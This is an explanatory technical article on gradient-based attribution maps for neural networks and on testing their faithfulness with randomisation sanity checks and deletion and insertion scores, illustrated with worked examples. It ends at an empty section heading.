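# Evaluating gradient-based attribution maps for images, audio and 3D volumes

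## What gradient-based attribution maps are and why they need testing

A gradient-based attribution map is an array of scores, one for each element of an input, computed from the derivatives of a trained neural network. Each score estimates how much its element mattered to one output of the network, such as the output for "dog". In a photograph the elements are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture. Engineers use these maps to find out why a network made a mistake, or whether it has learned an accidental pattern in its training data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) also suggest that a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a network's prediction.

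Dozens of methods exist, and their maps often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Either some of the maps are poor guides to the network or they measure different things. Both can be true at once, which is much of why the maps are hard to test.

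### Inputs, class scores and gradients

A network receives every input as an array of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in total. A sound recording is a waveform, a sequence of air pressure samples. At 16,000 samples a second, a five-second recording has 80,000 numbers. Many audio networks instead take a spectrogram, a two-dimensional array in which each bin holds the energy in one frequency band during a short stretch of time. A 3D volume such as a CT scan is a stack of slices made up of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Even a small cube of 128 voxels a side has about 2.1 million of them. The formulas below need only an array and a network with usable derivatives, so they work on all these types of data. Some researchers also apply them to wavelet coefficients, which describe an input by scale and position.

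A classifier turns the array into one number per class, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function named softmax then converts the logits S into probabilities that add up to 1:

Pⱼ = exp(Sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

An attribution map can explain either a class's logit or its probability, and the same method can give a different map for each. The probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car" give probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. If the logit for "dog" drops to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.987, although the logit for "cat" has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to generate images representing a class because they wanted evidence for that class, and a probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.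 Other papers attribute the probability, so a comparison has to use maps of the same output.

If f(x) is the chosen output and xᵢ is element i of the input, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes when only xᵢ changes slightly. If it equals 3, raising xᵢ by 0.001 raises f by about 0.003. The gradient is the array of these rates for all input elements. Training uses backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the output through the layers to find how each weight affects the output. With the weights held fixed, the same algorithm can continue back to the input and compute the gradient in a single pass.

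### The methods and their formulas

**Saliency** is the size of the gradient, without its sign:

Saliencyᵢ(x) = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

In a linear model, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues extended this reasoning to a neural network by treating it as approximately linear near a given image. For colour images, they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

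**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the element:

GIᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. An element whose value is already zero therefore always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight the ball, even when the network classifies it correctly.

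**SmoothGrad** is the answer of Smilkov and colleagues to noise in the gradient. They moved an image by a random step too small for a person to see, and the derivatives at one pixel fluctuated strongly along the way, while the network went on classifying every version correctly. They therefore average the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

Each copy gets fresh Gaussian noise ε. In the original experiments, noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave good maps, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible change. Some versions average the absolute values of the derivatives instead, which is a different method because derivatives of opposite sign no longer cancel. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient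 of any smoothed network.

**Integrated gradients** deals with flat stretches of the function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency and gradient times input both give zero, although the step from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Their method starts from a reference input x′, an "empty" input such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

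IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, and we can check the calculation by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′). This comparison doesn't test how the method divides the total, because any other smooth path from x′ to x gives scores with the same sum but possibly a different split.

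The scores also depend on the reference. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the reference as an uninformative input to which the model gives a near-zero score, and several inputs may fit that description. Sarpong and Commey work through the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). The correct scores are ½ and ½ from the reference (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from (1, 0), since only the second element changes between that reference and the input.

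**Expected gradients**, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoids the choice of a single reference. A black reference has the same blind spot for black pixels as gradient times input, so they draw references from the data and average:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here E is the average over data points x′ and positions t, with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scores now add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the data. The map therefore depends on the data set, and using another hospital's scans as references would produce a different map.

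**Grad-CAM** works at a deeper level of the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over its input, and each filter k produces a feature map Aₖ, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class logit over the Z positions of each feature map to get one weight per filter, and then add up the weighted feature maps:

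αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

The ReLU keeps only the positions that count as evidence for the class. In VGG, an image network, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so the map consists of 196 scores. Software enlarges the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring scores. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each original score covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. This enlargement produces the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM heatmap, and which of two pixels in the same patch scores higher carries almost no information about the network.

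### One linear model, several rankings

A model simple enough to compute by hand shows how much correct maps can differ. Let f(x) = w·x, with weights w = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8) and input x = (5, 1, 2, 0.25). The output is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.3. The last column of the table assumes the data has a mean of (4, 1, 1, 0.25).

| Feature | Gradient | Input value | Gradient × input | Expected gradients |
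|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |

The gradient map ranks feature 4 first and feature 1 last, and gradient times input reverses the whole order. SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient here because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. Integrated gradients from a reference of zeros gives the same result as gradient times input. Expected gradients ranks feature 3 first because that feature contributes most to the difference in output between this input and the average one.

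These maps are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. For example, adding 0.1 to feature 4 raises the output by 0.08, against 0.02 for feature 1. Gradient times input measures what each feature contributed compared with zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls these local and global attribution and explains them with an investment example. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the sum in investment A plus 10 times the sum in investment B. An extra dollar therefore grows more in B, but with $100,000 in A and $1,000 in B, A accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and B for $10,000.

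*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map can provide both local and global attribution, under weak definitions of each. The problem arises even in linear models. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant term, one more number than a map of D scores can hold.

This matters for testing because a test can unintentionally favour one of the two questions. Setting feature i of the linear model to zero lowers the output by exactly wᵢxᵢ, so a removal test with zeros must favour gradient times input over the gradient. Something similar probably happened in one of Erion and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, which keeps the features with high positive scores and sets the others to their mean. Expected gradients scored 3.731, integrated gradients 3.667, the plain gradient 0.096 and random scores 0.033. The plain gradient did little better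 than random scores, but it measures sensitivity, while the test measures contributions.

### Why no ground truth exists

Unlike the label for a photograph of a dog, the map that explains the label normally has no correct answer to compare it with. Smilkov and colleagues say this outright when they fall back on judging maps by eye. The network's weights can be inspected, but nobody can tell from millions of them which pixels mattered. People cannot supply the answer either. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation.

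Part of the problem would remain even with perfect knowledge of the network. In the earlier product model x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), setting either element to zero lowers the output by 1, which suggests that each should score 1. But setting both to zero also lowers the output by 1, which suggests that the scores should add up to 1. No pair of scores can meet both conditions, because one score per element can't represent interactions between elements. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for gradient times input, integrated gradients and three other methods, the scores of every subset of elements match the effect of removing that subset only if the model behaves linearly.

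They also show the consequence in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, while a method that blanks one pixel at a time did not. They then removed pixels in the order given by each map. Removing the pixels chosen by the one-at-a-time method had the larger effect on the output until about 20 pixels were gone, after which integrated gradients had the larger effect. Which map is better depends on whether the user is interested in single pixels or groups of pixels.

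Sundararajan and colleagues raise a further problem with every experiment of this kind. If removing a region that the map marks hardly changes the output, the map may be bad, but the network may also be behaving strangely, or the altered image may be so unlike the training data that the output means little. They could not think of an empirical test that separates these explanations, so they turned to axioms (conditions that any reasonable method should meet), including completeness.

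Axioms narrow the choice of attribution method, though less than it first seemed. The 2017 paper presented integrated gradients as the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer several new sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. Even a sound uniqueness theorem would not determine which reference input to use or show how well the map for a given scan describes a given network, which is what a user wants to know.

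### Faithfulness and plausibility

When there is no correct map to compare against, judging a map by whether it looks right confuses two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg separate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. Human ratings measure plausibility, and so do comparisons with regions that people have marked, because the marks record what the model should use.

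The Grad-CAM paper includes an example of maps that look implausible but seem to reflect what the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82% on a test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Other evidence supports these maps, even though they would look like a failure of the method to someone expecting a stethoscope or a uniform. The network mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 90%. A map centred on stethoscopes would have been more plausible but would have hidden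 the fault. The evidence for the Grad-CAM maps is indirect, since none of it checks them pixel by pixel.

The same paper also describes a harder case in the opposite direction, in which imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog made the network give "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the two animals, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness. A sceptic could object that the maps look sensible while the network's decision no longer does. This objection is not conclusive, because Grad-CAM explains a class's logit. A probability of about 10⁻²⁰ for "boxer" puts its logit about 46 below that of "airliner", and any remaining support for "boxer" may well still come from the dog, but looking at the heatmaps cannot show whether it does.

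Researchers also judge by eye when they design the methods. Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level for SmoothGrad by looking at the results, and they concede that the speckled maps it cleans up might be faithful if scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. They also change how the maps look by capping the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the picture almost black.

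Measuring whether maps help people does not show whether the maps are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from their user studies. They compared each map with an occlusion map, made by covering patches of the image and recording the change in the output. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful, and by this measure it is. But 0.254 is a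 weak correlation, and occlusion is itself an attribution method whose results depend on the size and colour of the patch.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful for every input, and they ask for graded measures instead of a yes or no. Several families of tests give such grades. Randomisation checks test whether the map changes when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Deletion and insertion scores track the output as elements are removed from the input or restored to it in the order the map ranks them, with a replacement value filling in for missing elements. Retraining tests fit a new network to data that lack the highest-ranked elements. Localisation scores measure how much of a map falls inside a region marked as relevant. Tests with planted evidence use a feature that the experimenter has put into the data or the model, so that at least part of the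 right answer is known. Sundararajan and colleagues had already questioned deletion and localisation in 2017, because removing pixels can produce images unlike anything the network saw in training, and a box around the object leaves out context that the network may use. In their example, a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf.

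## Checking that a map depends on the model

Before scoring a map, an evaluator can check whether it depends on the trained network at all. Looking plausible isn't enough. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network, but its output can look very much like an attribution map because people expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and looked at whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same can't help anyone debug the network, because it doesn't depend on what the network learned. This test takes the least work because it requires only a few extra maps per input, with no marked regions or replacement values.

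### How to run it

In the main version, cascading randomisation, the evaluator works down from the output:

1. Compute the map for one input and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers, and recompute the map for the same input and class.
3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Reset the next layer down as well, and repeat until no learned weights remain.

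Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages with Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and layer by layer with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). They also reset single layers, leaving the others unchanged, to see which layers a map depends on.

They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, and computed it both with the signs and on absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 images with random noise, and the average was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

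The random-label variant takes longer because it requires training a second network. The evaluator shuffles the training labels and trains the same architecture until it has memorised them (above 95% training accuracy in the original experiments). Its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. Maps from this network should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map for a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

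### The verdicts of 2018

Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed Adebayo and colleagues' test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights.

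For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of signed maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. A viewer could still make out the bird after several stages of randomization. Both formulas include the input as a factor, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

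Even then, the verdicts did not always follow from the similarity scores. Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as close to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

The paper also suggests why maps from random networks can resemble edge drawings. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, whatever the weights are. The failure of guided backpropagation became the paper's best-known result, and Sarpong and Commey still build it into their 2026 taxonomy. Later work has given good reasons to doubt that it holds in general.

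### Signs, shared zeros and noise

The dispute began with an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply by two of the inventors of integrated gradients, traced this result to the way the paper compared maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, so with a black reference they score zero whatever the network's weights. If two otherwise unrelated maps share that many zeros, the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98.

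When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after the first reset. Even this remaining correlation is weak evidence about the weights, because multiplying one image by two different random arrays gives results that correlate at 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

The later *Sanity Checks* paper reports signed and absolute results side by side, but Adebayo and colleagues maintained that such maps can mislead viewers. Both sides seem right, because the signed scores depend on the weights, but a viewer of a one-colour heatmap sees mostly the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the input's effect by computing integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the multiplication by the input difference.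 Without it, the SSIM between maps before and after randomisation was roughly half as high. They recommend that users compare the two versions of their own maps.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more general fault in SSIM. For each pair of patches A and B, the index includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is small. A method that outputs fresh noise every time would therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps have an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

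Cosine similarity can mislead in the other direction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image network with built-in attribution maps and reports how these maps changed after full randomisation. The rank correlation of the patches turned negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, against 0.10 by chance. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure. Smooth maps without negative scores nearly always have a high cosine similarity. For example, two unrelated maps whose scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 reach about 0.96.

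### What a randomised network still passes on

Even with a perfect similarity measure, we wouldn't know how much a map should change. Randomising the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers trained, and the top layers receive only what the lower ones pass on. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must give the lake low scores both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. They made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules. The maps still highlighted the outlines of a fish and a golf ball and still gave low scores to water and grass.

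Strong signals also tend to remain dominant when weights are random. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of signals, and every signal in one group is at least five times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that the weak group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When the researchers reset one late layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the logits still correlated clearly with the original ones and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful map should change little in this case, but the test counts the small change against the method.

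This argument is weaker once the cascade reaches the bottom, since no trained layer is left. Intermediate results, however, depend heavily on the order in which layers are reset. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) gives rank correlations for maps comparing a bee with a fly. At the fourth step, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when shuffling started at the top layer, −0.18 when it started at the bottom, and 0.92 when only a single layer's weights were shuffled.

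Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation check with an occlusion test on three networks. In the occlusion test, they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured the drop in the output. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the randomisation check, but clearly better than all of them in the occlusion test. They take this conflict as evidence against ranking methods by randomisation. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because blurring destroys edges, and a map that marks edges might do well for that reason alone. They conclude, more narrowly than their title suggests, that the check can show whether randomisation affects a map but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

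### When the image leaves only one place to look

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine whether a method passes the check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and a random network may too. A good method could then highlight the digit for both networks, and similar maps would not be evidence against the method. Most ImageNet photographs also show one centred object, so the same may happen there.

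They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on other parts of the input. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. The trained network reached an accuracy of about 0.77. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both pictures. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference, so both methods passed.

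This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model, but it doesn't show that the method is suitable for every use. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, and a radiologist using the bone-age network would still get the same picture from a trained and an untrained copy. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a carefully run check may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

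### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test), deals with noise by averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the input, before and after each reset, and comparing the averages. It resets layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

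Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. The evaluator sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of scores in each bin. The result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

One test measures the relative rise in a map's entropy after the network is randomised, because a random network should produce a more disordered map. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives 0.25. The test needs only two maps and avoids the choice of layer order. But entropy ignores where the scores are, so the result could be zero even if randomisation moved every high score to a different part of the image.

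The revised tests changed the rankings considerably, and efficient MPRT put guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. It also gave random maps lower scores than the original test did, though not always the lowest. Hedström and colleagues then measured reliability, which is whether a test's results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. One of the two new versions came first in each of the 16 settings, but the winning scores were only between about 0.55 and 0.74 out of 1, and many differences were small. Every attribution method they examined passed the simple yes-or-no check.

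*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, includes a control that may be more useful than either revision. It compares maps from differently randomised networks with each other, as well as with the trained network's map, to show how much similarity the input and the architecture produce on their own. A correlation of 0.4 between trained and random networks' maps would be worrying if the random networks' maps correlated with each other at 0.1, but much less so if they correlated at 0.8. For integrated gradients, the trained network's maps always resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled each other.

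Recent papers still run the check in incompatible ways. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) resets the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the entropy version on satellite images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) lists passing the test among the merits of a new attribution method. To interpret that result, a reader needs to know which layers were reset, which similarity measure was used and how signs were treated.

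### What a pass is worth

A map can depend entirely on the weights and still rank the input elements wrongly. If a method passes the check, reversing the sign of all its scores doesn't change the signed rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, because both maps flip, but the most important pixel now ranks last. Moving every score to a different pixel, with the same fixed shuffle for both maps, doesn't change the correlation either. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Given the problems with signs, layers and tasks, passing a check is necessary only if the check would detect a real change.

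A map can also change when it shouldn't, so a large change is not in itself a sign of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a test in which an adjustment to the model exactly cancels a shift of the input, so the model's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues introduced this idea. In the linear model from the previous section, adding 10 to all four features and subtracting 18 from the output leaves the result at 2.3. The gradient stays the same, but gradient times input goes from (1.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2) to (3.0, 5.5, 3.6, 8.2), and feature 1 drops from first place to last.

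Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tracked deletion and insertion scores, rather than similarity measures, as they randomized the layers of a ResNet-34. They used DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. The scores generally got worse as more layers were randomized. However, maps from the completely random network still scored slightly better than random noise on deletion, which suggests that the architecture alone can account for a small part of a map's score.

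## Computing deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion scores test the map's ranking of elements, which the randomisation check does not. If the output depends on the highest-ranked elements, it should fall early when the evaluator removes them first, and rise early when the evaluator adds them first to an empty input. Neither test needs labels or marked regions.

### From flipped pixels to a single number

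Bach and colleagues (2015) ran the first version of the deletion test in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They trained a network on MNIST images of handwritten digits, whose pixels were nearly all −1 or 1, then flipped pixels (multiplied them by −1) in order of their LRP scores. On 1,011 threes and 983 fours, flipping the highest-scoring pixels made the output for the correct digit fall sharply, while flipping pixels with scores near zero lowered it only slowly. Some high-scoring pixels were in the empty background, and flipping them turned threes into eights, because the gaps on the left of a three distinguish it from an eight. Comparing the scores with the outline of the digit would have counted these background scores as errors.

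A pixel in a photograph has no obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore divided photographs into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote them with random values, most relevant region first. They summarised each curve as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ ( f(x) − f(xₖ) ), for k = 0 to L

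Here xₖ is the image after k removals, and a higher value indicates a better map. The study removed 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, and averaged over 5,040 images from each of three data sets, with random removal order as a control. LRP scored highest on all three. Gradient maps did worse than the random order on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, but with the same network they did better than random, at least for the early removals, on scenes from the collection used for training.

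In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the two scores the form most papers now use. They continued the removal until nothing was left, measured the area under the curve and added the insertion test. RISE is also an attribution method. It applies thousands of random masks to an image and averages them, weighting each mask by the model's output for the masked image. On ResNet50 it scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

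### The procedure

1. Compute the map for one class, and combine the colour channels so that each pixel has one score.
2. Sort the elements from the highest score to the lowest, breaking ties at random.
3. For deletion, start from the original input and put the replacement value in place of the next N elements. For insertion, start from an input made up only of replacement values and restore the next N elements.
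4. Run the network on the altered input and record its output for the same class. Go back to step 3 until no elements remain.
5. Plot the outputs, including the one before the first change, against the fraction of elements removed or restored, and compute the area under the curve.
6. Average the areas over many inputs.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with random orderings and compare.

With K equal chunks and outputs f₀, f₁, …, f_K, the area is

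A = (1/K) × ( f₀/2 + f₁ + … + f_{K−1} + f_K/2 )

Dividing A by the output for the intact input gives a normalised score.

The area under a deletion curve does not determine how many pixels must be removed before the output reaches 0. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) give the example of an albatross photograph for which integrated gradients has a deletion score of 0.27. They interpret this as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network completely stops recognizing the albatross. That is exact only if the output stays at 1 up to that point and then drops to 0. The area is also 0.27 if the output falls in a straight line from 1 and reaches 0 when 54% of the pixels have been removed.

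Averages also hide large differences between images. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports mean insertion scores on ImageNet of 0.50 for RISE and 0.27 for integrated gradients, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.23. The method with the better average can easily do worse on a given image. Since every method runs on the same images, evaluators should compare methods image by image, which can reveal a reliable difference even when scores vary this much.

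### The scores for a linear model

The four-feature model from the first section has an output of 2.3, to which the features contribute 1.0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. With zero as the replacement value and one feature per step, the calculation looks like this:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input (1, 3, 2, 4) | 2.3, 1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 0.364 | 0, 1.0, 1.6, 2.1, 2.3 | 0.636 |
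| Gradient (4, 2, 3, 1) | 2.3, 2.1, 1.6, 1.0, 0 | 0.636 | 0, 0.2, 0.7, 1.3, 2.3 | 0.364 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 2.3, 1.725, 1.15, 0.575, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.575, 1.15, 1.725, 2.3 | 0.5 |

For the first row, the area is (1.15 + 1.3 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.8375, and dividing by 2.3 gives 0.364. No order scores better, and the gradient order gets the worst possible scores because it is the reverse. A score worse than random can therefore mean that the map measures sensitivity instead of contributions. This can't be the whole explanation for Samek and colleagues' result on SUN397, because the same method and network did better on the other scenes. They suggest that the SUN397 images were too unlike the network's training data.

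The order in which tied features are removed can also change the score. Expected gradients gives features 2 and 4 attributions of zero, so its deletion score is 0.408 if feature 2 is removed first and 0.440 if feature 4 is. The ReLU in Grad-CAM can also leave large areas tied at zero.

The random score is 0.5 here because the model is additive, meaning that each feature changes the output by the same amount whatever else is missing. Hama and colleagues prove that in an additive model, the area under the average curve for random orders equals the area under a straight line between its endpoints, and that interactions between features can make the two areas differ. Evaluators therefore have to measure the random score for each network and data set. A single random order isn't enough, since in this example it could score anything from 0.364 to 0.636.

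### Variants of the score

Most-relevant-first order means removing the highest-ranked elements first. In least-relevant-first order, the output should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. For gradient × input, the outputs in this second order are 2.3, 2.1, 1.6, 1.0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.636. Some evaluators use the area between the curves for the two orders, which is 0.272 here.

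Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) subtract the deletion score from the insertion score in *POLY-CAM*. The difference is also 0.272 for gradient × input, compared with −0.272 for the gradient and 0 for random orders. A single number is convenient, but you can't tell from it whether a map did well on both tests or very well on one. The AOPC over all four steps is 1.4 for gradient × input, 0.9 for the gradient and 1.15 for random orders.

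All of these scores use only the order of the elements. Correlation scores such as μ-fidelity also use the size of each score. The evaluator draws many random sets S of a fixed size, replaces the elements in each set together, and computes

μ-fidelity = corr( Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

where aᵢ is the map's score for element i. Over all pairs of features in the linear model, gradient × input has a correlation of 1 and the gradient −0.93. Squaring the gradient × input scores leaves the deletion score unchanged, because the order stays the same, but lowers the correlation to 0.98. Møller and colleagues point out that criteria of this kind basically assume a linear relationship between the scores and the change in output. They are appropriate for a method that claims to divide up the output, but they can penalise one that only claims to rank.

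### Settings that change the result

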